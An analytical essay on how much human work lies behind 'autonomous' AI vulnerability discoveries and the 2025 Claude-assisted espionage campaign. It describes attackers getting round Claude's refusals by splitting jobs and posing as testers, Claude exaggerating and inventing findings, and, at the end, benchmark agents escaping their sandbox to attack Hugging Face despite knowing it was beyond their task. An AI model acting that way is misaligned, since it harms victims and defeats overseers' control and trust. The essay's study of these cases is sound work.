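His claim that defenders gain far more from AI than attackers is still unsettled. The security research blog post *In the last 3-4 months, AI models have made an immense jump* argues that current agents help attackers more, but expects software to improve once developers have worked through the flood of bug reports.

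## How much human work can stand behind an "autonomous" discovery?

A company may call a discovery autonomous even if people chose the target, designed the search, checked the findings and filed the report. In the claims of 2025 and 2026, the word usually covers only the middle of the process, when a model reads code or probes a website without human direction. Whether this work should be called autonomous depends on what people did before and after it, which companies seldom report in full.

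Three accounts show how people and software divided the work. *The Road to Top 1*, by the start-up XBOW, describes how the company's AI tester, also called XBOW, came first in a US ranking of bug hunters in 2025. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes how OpenAI's o3 pointed him to a previously unknown flaw in Linux in May 2025. Carlini and colleagues credit Claude Mythos Preview with finding and exploiting a flaw in FreeBSD "fully autonomously".

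| Job | XBOW, company websites | Heelan and o3, Linux | Mythos Preview, FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the target | Companies set the limits; XBOW's staff and their ranking software chose within them | Heelan | Anthropic's staff |
| Narrowed the search | The same ranking software | Heelan | The model, which ranked the files |
| Ran the tests | The AI tester | Nobody, since o3 only read the code | The model |
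| Judged the output | Automatic checks, then XBOW's security team, then the companies | Heelan | Another copy of the model, then people |
| Reported the flaw | XBOW, after its staff had reviewed the finding | Heelan | Anthropic's staff |

In all three cases, people chose the target and checked the result before reporting it. The cases differ mainly in the second and third rows.

### XBOW's place on HackerOne

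HackerOne is a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems, often for a reward. XBOW wrote in a post that its product is "fully autonomous" and needs no human input, but the same post describes quite a lot of human input.

Much of the human work behind XBOW's discoveries came before the testing. HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and each company sets rules for what outsiders may test. XBOW's staff extracted these rules with language models and "some manual curation". The staff made mistakes, and one company removed XBOW because the company's rules did not allow automatic scanners. The staff also built software that scored websites by features such as login forms and the number of reachable pages. The software grouped near-identical sites so that the AI tester would not attack the same thing repeatedly.

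The tester then worked alone. When it flagged a possible flaw, an automatic "validator" checked the finding. With cross-site scripting, for example, a browser visited the page to see whether the planted script ran. Some validators used a language model, but in NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor who works on XBOW, warned against trusting language models "when they tell you there's a vulnerability". He preferred checks that give the same answer every time.

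XBOW's security team reviewed the findings before submission because HackerOne requires this for automated tools. The company does not say how many findings the team rejected, so it is unclear how much the tester's ranking depended on human review. If the team rejected almost nothing, the tester could have earned nearly the same ranking without the review, but if they rejected nine findings in ten, the ranking mostly reflects the team's judgement.

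XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that between 0 and 10 percent of findings were false positives, depending on the type of flaw. It is unclear from the article whether he meant findings before or after the staff review. If he meant before, the staff would have had to remove at most about 120 to arrive at the roughly 1,060 that XBOW submitted.

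The companies' verdicts were more mixed than XBOW's summary of them. XBOW wrote that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners". This cannot be right, because its own figures include 158 reports that were still new or awaiting review. For the other 886, the verdicts were:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not yet fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
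| "Informative", usually meaning that no action is needed | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

The companies therefore accepted 49 percent of the reports they had judged, or 72 percent if duplicates count as real flaws that somebody else had reported first. XBOW explains that many of the "informative" reports concerned types of flaw that companies had excluded from their programmes. This is a fair defence of the tester's technical accuracy, but the tester was also responsible for checking what each programme excluded.

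The ranking measured reputation points, which HackerOne awards for the number and complexity of flaws. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW did well on volume but "does not yet excel in business impact". XBOW's figures fit this, since companies rated two thirds of the flaws it submitted over 90 days as medium or low severity. HackerOne later separated companies from individuals in its rankings. Prins said XBOW was not comparable to one person because it had several people and venture funding behind it.

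De Moor described the product more carefully in the interview than his company did in the post. He called it "a completely autonomous system" and added that somebody has to decide where to point it, and may supply passwords or other information. He also said that engineers have to adjust the system if a task takes more than 100 attempts. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, called XBOW "autonomous within the scope you set for it", which is probably the most accurate short description.

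By August, XBOW (2025) said its product "augments teams" and relieves human testers of routine work. It had stopped trying to climb the ranking and wanted to test customers' software before release.

### Heelan's hundred runs

Heelan used less automation than XBOW and reported much more about what went wrong. He gave o3 only text to read, with no tools or scaffold. He also did not call the discovery autonomous, and the title of his post, which begins "How I used o3", suggests that he directed the work.

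He had been examining ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and had found a flaw there by hand. It was a use-after-free, in which a program frees a piece of memory and later uses it as if it still held the old data. He decided to test whether o3 could find the same flaw.

He gave o3 the code that handles one command and every function it calls, down to three levels, which came to about 3,300 lines. He wanted a rule that an automatic tool could follow, rather than just picking suspicious functions, but he set the depth at three because the known flaw required it. He also explained how ksmbd works and told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws.

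In 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times and produced 28 false reports. These counts add up to 102, so either a number is slightly off or some runs produced more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

Then he gave o3 the code for all the commands at once, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once. But the other answers included a report of a similar flaw he had not known about, now CVE-2025-37899. Two connections can share one login session. If one logs off, ksmbd discards the record of the user while the other may still be using it.

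The discovery was real, since no one had told o3 where the flaw was. But Heelan had chosen the program, the part of it to examine and the class of flaw to look for, and he had to recognise the one report of the new flaw among many wrong ones. He estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

o3 also corrected him. His proposed fix for the older flaw cleared the reference to the discarded record. While reading o3's report on the new flaw, he realised that this was not enough, because another connection could use the record just before the program cleared the reference. Some of o3's earlier reports had already pointed this out. He admitted that, with so many false positives, he might not have read them carefully enough to notice.

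Because Heelan published the failures, readers can work out how much searching the result required. If each run has a probability *p* of finding a flaw, the number of runs needed for a 90 percent chance of finding it at least once is

*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *p*),

which gives 28 runs at 8 percent and 230 runs at 1 percent. Making the code three to four times longer therefore multiplied the necessary runs by about eight, although the second rate rests on a single success and could easily be off by a factor of several.

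His post is a good model for similar claims. He links to the prompts and sample reports, gives results for weaker models, and admits that he had to recreate the code file after deleting the original. He called his instruction to avoid false positives "a prayer" because he had not tested whether it helped. The main omission is the number of runs that reported the new flaw.

### What "fully autonomously" covers

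Carlini and colleagues are among the few who define their term. They use "fully autonomously" to mean that "no human was involved in either the discovery or exploitation" of the flaw after someone made the first request. They apply it to CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old flaw in the part of FreeBSD that shares files over a network. The program could copy up to 400 bytes from an incoming message into a space with room for 96, and an attacker could use the excess to take over the machine without logging in.

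The search began in an isolated container with no internet access, which held FreeBSD and its source code. The request was essentially to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet or checks passwords might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then each took a file, starting with the highest rated. Each copy could read the code, run the program and add debugging tools to test its ideas.

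At the end, another copy of the model received each bug report with the request "Can you please confirm if it's real and interesting?" This removed real bugs that mattered only in obscure situations. Staff had also asked for working exploits so that they could submit the most serious bugs first. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model produced an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw.

If this account is accurate, the result meets the definition. The model itself narrowed down the code to examine, a step Heelan had done by hand. The flaw was unpublished and the model was offline, so Rohlf's objection to the 2024 papers, that the agent could have looked up the exploit, does not apply.

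But the definition covers only the work between the request and the exploit. Anthropic's staff chose FreeBSD, built the scaffold, wrote the filter's instructions and reported the flaw. Carlini and colleagues also chose to focus on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm them almost perfectly and partly because their team had experience checking them. They had no such check for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login that lets the wrong person in. A search for those would need more human judgement at the end and could still count as fully autonomous.

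A request can also contain a lot of information. In another test, Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Carlini and colleagues say two of these exploits were written "completely autonomously", which is true by their definition even though people had supplied the flaws.

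Heelan's o3 result would also meet the discovery half of the definition, because he did all his work before prompting the model or after it answered. But he chose the code and the class of flaw, while Mythos Preview started with a whole operating system. A definition that gives both results the same label misses this difference, which is the most impressive part of Anthropic's result.

The FreeBSD project's advisory of 26 March, as quoted in Calif's *MAD Bugs*, describes the discovery differently, crediting "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". This acknowledges the person who chose the target and reported the flaw, but advisories normally name people, so the credit doesn't show how much the model did.

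The strongest argument for Anthropic's usage is that the remaining human work did not always require much skill. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. An attacker could choose a target just as easily. The definition covers the steps that used to require an expert, which matters to someone worried about attacks.

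### Where people helped with the exploit

Anthropic's browser exploits involved different amounts of human work. For several browsers, Mythos Preview found flaws that let it read and write memory, and combined them into a first exploit "fully autonomously". Carlini and colleagues then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase" the exploit's severity. One improved exploit let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the visitor's bank. Another added two steps, so that a victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to be able to write to the core of the operating system.

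Staff took part in producing these results, which had the most serious consequences, but the post does not describe what they did. They may have suggested which flaws to combine or only told the model to keep going.

The post's introduction lists a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped two layers of protection, without mentioning any human contribution. A later passage gives an exploit of this kind as an example of what the model can "autonomously write". If this is the exploit that staff helped to improve, the post uses "autonomously" for work that its own definition excludes. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is, because the details are still secret.

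Carlini and colleagues contrast Mythos Preview's work on the FreeBSD flaw with that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. They note that an independent company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw, but only with human guidance. The company was almost certainly Calif, a security research firm. On 29 March, three days after the advisory, Calif asked Claude for an exploit at 9:45 a.m. and had one by 5 p.m. Claude worked for about four hours, and the person supervising it was away from the keyboard for much of the day.

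The model Calif used started with a published flaw, while Mythos Preview had to find the flaw first, so Mythos Preview did more work with less help. But "human guidance" may suggest closer supervision than Calif describes. If someone checks in a few times over an afternoon, the exploit is not fully autonomous by Anthropic's definition, though it may save nearly as much expert labour as a fully autonomous one.

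In August 2026, Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* presented three more FreeBSD exploits that Opus 4.6 had helped produce in March. It included the exact prompts so that readers could judge "how much of it was steering and how much was the model".

### Eight small models and one function

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, the security company AISLE tested whether much cheaper models could recognise the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight models only the FreeBSD function that contained CVE-2026-4747. He told them that the function handled login data from the network and that the sender controlled the length. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

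The OpenBSD flaw, which depends on numbers wrapping around, was much harder. Fort again supplied the relevant code, with a hint to consider wraparound. GPT-OSS-120b was the only one of the eight models to recover the whole chain of mistakes, though Kimi K2 recovered much of it. Qwen3 32B, which had given the FreeBSD flaw the correct severity score, described the OpenBSD code as "robust to such scenarios".

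Fort concluded that much of the ability to analyse such flaws was already widely available and that Anthropic had made it seem more exclusive than it was. He did not claim that small models could do everything Mythos Preview had done. He wrote that his tests gave an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and that none of the models had used tools or produced a tested exploit. None of them produced the technique Mythos Preview used to deliver an attack too long for one message.

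Someone who shows a model the right function has already done much of the work of finding the flaw, because they know where it is. The model also has far fewer chances to be wrong, since it doesn't have to judge the rest of the code. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding the needle in a haystack.

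A model that called every function vulnerable would have scored eight out of eight on the FreeBSD test. Chase Brower, a reader, checked for this by giving one of the models the repaired function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions and added the results to his post. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code and in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code.

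Suppose these models examined 1,000 functions, of which one had a flaw. At the same rates, they would report

1 × 1 + 999 × 12/18 = 667

flaws, and 666 of them would be false. This is too pessimistic for ordinary code, since a repaired function looks a lot like a vulnerable one and Fort's prompt encouraged the models to find something. But even a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would leave about 50 false reports for every real one, which happens to be the ratio Heelan estimated for o3.

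### When the models got the whole file

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, repeated the test with less help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Five models each had eight attempts at the complete file containing each flaw. They included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were far more capable than most of the models in Fort's test. None of the five fully identified either flaw.

The detailed scores are better than that summary suggests. On the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of its eight attempts, but each time it put a different bug first. GPT-5.4 named it as the main finding twice and explained part of the mechanism. On the OpenBSD file, Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function every time, but put it first only once. A patient human reader might have found both flaws by checking all the answers, including the wrong ones.

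When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, the models did much better. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 described part of the FreeBSD mechanism in all 16 attempts but never earned full marks, which Semgrep gave only for identifying the exact overflow. Opus 4.6 also identified at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts. Semgrep's results support Fort's claim about recognition and show how much recognition depends on the choice of excerpt.

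Semgrep was a little unfair to say that AISLE's prompts precisely described how each flaw worked. The OpenBSD hint came close, but the FreeBSD prompt explained only what the function did and where the data came from.

Eight failures are also weak evidence that a model can never find a flaw. If Opus 4.6 had an 8 percent chance of success in each attempt, the same rate as o3 in Heelan's smaller test, it would fail all eight attempts about half the time (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51). By comparison, Anthropic ran its scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD.

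Vidoc Security got a different result from the same two leading models. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the company also started with the whole file, but first asked the model to divide it into parts. A separate agent then examined each part and could look at the rest of the code. Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw.

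| Test | What people supplied | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The right function and context or a hint | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep, one function | The right function | None in full, but often in part | 4 of 40 attempts in full, one of which called the code safe |
| Semgrep, whole file | The right file | None in full | None in full |
| Vidoc Security | The right file, which the model divided | 6 of 6 attempts | 3 of 6 attempts |

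In Vidoc Security's test, the model itself divided the FreeBSD file into 42 parts, and the flaw was in the thirtieth. This weakens the objection that a person must choose the excerpt. But people chose the file knowing it contained a serious flaw, and Vidoc does not report how many false alarms the agents raised on the other 41 parts. Vidoc also did not try to reproduce Anthropic's exploit.

All the companies in this dispute have something to sell, and their conclusions suit their products. AISLE sells a system that can use any model, and Fort concluded that the system matters more than the model. AISLE has also compared its count of FreeBSD advisories with Mythos Preview's, and noted that it would lead three to two if CVE-2026-4747 did not count. Semgrep found that models do better after conventional software has narrowed the search, and called this result "not unwelcome". Vidoc Security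 concluded that the hard part is checking and prioritising findings, which its product does. Anthropic sells access to Claude, and in its report it presented Mythos Preview as a large step beyond other models. These interests are a reason to look at the scores before the headlines, and the three critics published enough detail for readers to do so.

### A search without a chosen file

Fort accepted that giving a model the right function was too generous, and built a scanner to go through a whole program. *System Over Model* describes how a cheap model writes a short briefing on every file, checks the file for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. The scanner does not rank the files, because the model is cheap enough to run on all of them.

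He first tried it on the 1,653-line file that contained CVE-2026-4747. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. The repeated reviews seem to have greatly reduced false alarms, although the group of models differed slightly from the one in his earlier test. He reports no such test for the OpenBSD flaw.

Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The run took ten hours, and the computing for this and all his other experiments cost less than $100. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. He sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of AI coding assistants. Several were real bugs that nobody had reported, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed at least one.

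Nobody told the model where to look, but the scanner's prompts contained AISLE's knowledge of common memory errors, and a person decided which findings deserved attention. The $100 does not include that person's time. Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 findings turned out to be wrong. The scan also does not show whether CVE-2026-4747 would have ranked high enough among the hundreds of findings for anyone to examine it.

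## Was the espionage campaign reported in November 2025 80 to 90 percent autonomous?

Claude may well have carried out 80 to 90 percent of the individual steps in the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025, but that does not make the campaign 80 to 90 percent autonomous. People built the attack system, chose the targets and approved the main escalations, and a percentage of steps does not include most of that work.

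Heelan and XBOW could describe their own share of the work behind a discovery, but spies don't publish such accounts. Nearly everything known about this campaign therefore comes from Anthropic, which could see what the attackers did with Claude and little else.

### What Claude and the operators did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group the company calls GTG-1002, which it believes works for the Chinese state. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to the news summary *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

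Anthropic noticed the group in mid-September 2025. The group was using Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after it noticed the group, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

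The operators had built a framework that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to attack computers, but each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defences.

| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
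|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Entered a target and persuaded Claude that the work was defensive |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for possible flaws | Started the work |
| Exploitation | Found flaws, then wrote and tested attacks | Reviewed the findings and approved the exploitation |
| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and certificates and tested where they worked | Reviewed them and authorised their use, especially on sensitive systems |
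| Taking data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take and keep |
| Documentation | Recorded the stolen credentials, the data and the progress of the attack | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

Anthropic gives times for two examples. In the first, an intrusion, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operators for two to ten minutes. Claude scanned the target, found a server-side request forgery flaw, wrote an attack for it and checked that the attack worked. An operator then reviewed the findings and approved the exploitation. In the second, a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operators for five to twenty minutes.

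The operators gave their approval rather late in both examples. Claude had already tested its attack when an operator gave permission to use it. In the database theft, it had created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before an operator approved the final selection of data. The operators controlled the main transitions, but Claude took some important steps between them.

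### Four to six decisions

The report names three steps that people approved: moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials to reach other systems, and deciding which data to take. In the web announcement of the same title, Anthropic estimated that people had to intervene at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", but it does not list them. The choice of target would be a fourth, and decisions about access to particularly sensitive systems could account for one or two more.

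The estimate is also ambiguous because Anthropic's report sometimes uses "campaign" for the whole operation and sometimes for the attack on a single target. If the operators made four to six decisions per target, 30 targets would require 120 to 180 decisions. The actual number would be lower, since most of the attacks failed and many probably never reached the later approvals.

In CyberScoop's *China's ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained that Claude would list the systems it had found but not test them for weaknesses until a person had reviewed the list. He called the campaign the most autonomous misuse his team had seen, but said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

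CyberScoop describes the human review as constant, while Anthropic describes the operators' involvement as minimal. Both can be accurate if the operators looked at Claude's work at every stage but spent only a few minutes on it.

The attackers' working hours also suggest that the system depended on people. According to CyberScoop, they mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently did nothing on a Chinese holiday. CyberScoop lists these habits among the signs that the group was Chinese, but they are also relevant to autonomy, because a system that needed nobody could have continued overnight and through the weekend. The hours fit a process that regularly stops for approval, although they would also fit one that people started every morning and switched off every evening.

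### Between the title and the small print

Anthropic's claims become more qualified further into the report. The title calls the campaign "AI-orchestrated". The summary describes an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but mentions in the same sentence that human operators selected the targets. A later section, headed "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision", lists the approvals.

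The word "orchestrated" is also ambiguous. Anthropic writes that Claude divided complex attacks into smaller tasks, which is a form of orchestration, but also that the framework's "orchestration logic" tracked the attack, managed the transitions between phases and combined the results. If this logic was ordinary software, the people who wrote it had decided in advance how some of the coordination would work.

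Other sentences are easy to misread because they combine autonomy and direction. For example, Anthropic writes that the attackers "directed Claude to independently query databases". Claude worked out the queries, but only because a person had told it to look for data.

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the announcement's claim that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". At three requests per second, 3,000 requests take almost 17 minutes, compared with a few seconds at most at the rate first claimed. The correction note lists no change to the 80 to 90 percent figure.

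The error matters because Anthropic argues that the pace "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing commands. But sqlmap and other conventional tools can also send several requests per second, so the speed does not show whether Claude or a person decided what to do. The hours of varied work between approvals are better evidence of autonomy, if Anthropic's two examples are typical.

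### 80 to 90 percent of what?

The report gives 80 to 90 percent as a share of "tactical" operations or work, while the announcement gives it as a share of "the campaign". The announcement's claim is larger, since a campaign also includes choosing victims, preparing tools and deciding what to steal.

News outlets mostly used the larger version of the claim or made up their own. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) described the figure as a share of the "intrusion lifecycle". Help Net Security's headline, *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, also omits the lower end of the range, although the article quotes Anthropic's sentence about tactical work.

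Anthropic also estimates that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The two ranges add up neatly, but they are shares of different things. Suppose that *s* is the share of total effort that went into strategy, all of it human, and that Claude did a share *a* of the remaining, tactical work. Claude's share of the total is then

*a* × (1 − *s*).

For people to have contributed no more than 20 percent overall, this must be at least 0.8. If *a* is 0.9, *s* can be at most 0.11, and if *a* is 0.8, *s* must be zero. Assuming Anthropic measured both kinds of work in the same way, the company's two estimates can therefore both be right only if strategy was no more than about a ninth of the total effort.

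A human share of 10 to 20 percent seems too low if the total includes building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". People had to write the software, set up servers and connect Claude to a collection of hacking tools. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button. Anthropic probably left the preparation out of its estimate, and may have been unable to include it, because the company acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude.

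The times in the two examples do not explain the estimate either. If the operators' shorter times go with Claude's shorter times, and their longer times with Claude's longer ones, the operators supplied 3 to 5 percent of the combined working time. Even if they worked ten minutes for each hour of Claude's work, their share would be 14 percent. Anthropic writes that it considered the speed, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but does not explain how it turned these into a percentage.

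### An invented campaign

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose attackers use an AI system against one company, and the AI system carries out 1,800 of the 2,000 logged actions while the operators carry out the other 200. The AI system works for 30 hours. The operators spend 34 hours building the framework and then six hours supervising the AI system. The operators also make all five decisions about whether to escalate the attack.

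| What one counts | AI system | Operators | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged actions | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Working time during the attack | 30 hours | 6 hours | 83% |
| Working time including preparation | 30 hours | 40 hours | 43% |
| Decisions to escalate | 0 | 5 | 0% |

None of these percentages is wrong, but "90 percent autonomous" would give most readers a poor idea of who was in charge.

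The share of actions is particularly easy to inflate. If the AI system also ran a script that tried 18,200 passwords, and the log counted each attempt as an action, its share would rise from 90 to 99 percent, even though the operators would have as much control as before.

Working time is less arbitrary, but it has problems too. If ten copies of the model worked side by side for those 30 hours, one could count 300 hours instead of 30, which would raise the AI share including preparation from 43 to 88 percent. The preparation also matters less when attackers reuse the framework. Spread over 30 companies, the 34 hours of building come to just over one hour per company, which would raise the share from 43 to about 81 percent even with six hours of supervision for each.

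This is a reasonable argument for giving the framework less weight in a large campaign. GTG-1002 built it once and aimed it at roughly 30 organisations. A group planning a single attack would have gained less from the same effort.

The labour saved may matter more to an attacker than any of these shares. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. If one operator could replace ten, the system cut the operating staff by 90 percent, which is close to the published figure. Klein did not say the published figure came from this comparison, which again leaves out the people who built the framework.

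### Tentler's 90 percent

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could make AI models do things that nobody else could. He asked why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time but not do the same for other users. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes his comments.

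But the 80 to 90 percent figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how often its attacks succeeded. Only a handful of the roughly 30 targets ended in confirmed intrusions. Even if "a handful" means six, the success rate was 20 percent.

Anthropic's account also partly addresses Tentler's doubt. The attackers did have trouble with Claude, since they had to hide the purpose of its tasks, build software around it and deal with false results. A casual user who asks Claude to break into a company has done none of this. But Anthropic published neither the prompts nor the failed attempts, so outsiders cannot tell how often Claude refused or how many times the attackers had to try again.

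Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, cybersecurity researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the case that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Anthropic had an interest in making Claude look capable, and it used the report to recommend AI for defence. LeCun had an interest too, since he worked for a competitor, but neither interest is evidence of how much of the attack Claude carried out.

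### The missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces left by an attacker, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files. Defenders use them to check whether the same attacker has been in their own systems. Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no "actionable intelligence", CyberScoop reports.

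Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with the company. That may have helped some defenders, but it did not let the public check Anthropic's account.

Beaumont was right that published indicators would have been useful. They could have helped outsiders confirm that the attacks took place, but would have done little to show how autonomous the attacks were, because a network address in a victim's log looks the same whether Claude or an operator chose the next step.

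To check the percentage, outsiders would need Anthropic to disclose how many instructions the operators gave, how many actions Claude took between instructions, and how often people rejected or corrected its work. Anthropic could probably publish these counts without naming victims or revealing how the attacks worked.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for much the same information. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but pointed out that outsiders didn't know how often people had intervened or how reliable Claude's output was. She also wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers "could have done with standard tooling".

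### Ordinary tools

Easterly's last question is hard to answer because GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free, open-source hacking tools. Anthropic lists network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. Beaumont objected that such techniques were familiar and that defenders already knew how to detect them. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports a broader objection from several researchers. They had found that AI agents could not yet complete many-step tasks without human help and did not automate attacks much better than decades-old tools.

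Anthropic does not dispute the first part. It writes that the attackers' own development focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, answered that the innovation was the framework, not any single tool. He thought the campaign looked more like a research project on using AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation, and he would expect such a project to start with free tools.

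Uren's answer addresses whether the campaign was interesting, but the tools still make the percentage harder to interpret. When Claude starts a scanner that checks ten thousand addresses, part of the automation comes from a program that a human operator could have started with one command. Claude's contribution is choosing the scanner, reading its output and deciding what to try next. A percentage of "tactical work" may include both the scanner's work and Claude's.

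The claim that agents could not complete multi-step tasks is harder to reconcile with other evidence from 2025. XBOW's tester was already finding flaws in company websites without help between its instructions and its report. Anthropic's example, in which Claude went from a scan to a working attack before anyone reviewed it, goes only a little beyond that, though it may be one of the better examples.

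### Fabricated results

Anthropic itself gave one of the best reasons to doubt that the campaign could have run without people. Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic writes that the attackers had to carefully check all of Claude's claims, and calls this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

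Anthropic stated this limitation in the report's summary, though some coverage presented it as something the company's critics had exposed. The company held that the campaign was largely autonomous and that full autonomy was still some way off.

The admission does not fit easily with the short times in the examples. If the operators validated everything carefully, two to ten minutes was not long to review a scan, a flaw and a newly written attack. The framework may have tested most claims automatically, for instance by trying a password. The examples may also show attacks that went smoothly, or leave out some of the checking. Each possibility would imply a different amount of human work.

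Several experts found Anthropic's account plausible despite these gaps. Uren was surprised by how sceptical others were of it. In his reading, Claude did the "hands on keyboard" work, while people kept "management-level decisions" about risk and which intelligence to collect. He thought attackers who pursue many victims at once could accept occasional mistakes, because they can move on to the next victim. Mistakes would be a bigger problem for agencies that need to get into one well-defended system.

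Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that tools such as Claude clearly gave attackers speed and scale, but she questioned whether that was enough to make up for the tools' limitations. John Watters, who runs the security firm iCounter, told Axios that the campaign was "simply the tip of the iceberg".

Axios also mentioned experts' warnings that "fully autonomous" attacks were 12 to 18 months away, and explained the term as an entire operation with "minimal human input". GTG-1002 nearly fits that description, because Anthropic describes the operators' direct involvement as minimal, but it is not fully autonomous in Anthropic's own usage, which excludes attacks that still need people to check the results.

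Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, avoided the problem in a later report on a different Chinese-speaking attacker, who controlled an agent based on the DeepSeek model through Telegram. The agent looked for targets, collected exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention, but the attacks with confirmed impact came from manual exploitation. Counting actions might have made this campaign look mostly autonomous, even though a person did the part known to have worked. Unit 42 still calls it an "autonomous hacking campaign", but the report's summary shows which part was autonomous.

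### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous agent system before it knew which model was responsible. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack. These showed that agents were involved, but not whose they were or whether a person had sent them.

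The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on *ExploitGym*, the exploit-writing benchmark, when the models got out of their isolated test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the attack as evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, reached a similar conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that all or nearly all of the agents involved had started with *ExploitGym* tasks. The agents' instructions allowed them to attack only a test program, and only through one specified flaw. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but did it anyway.

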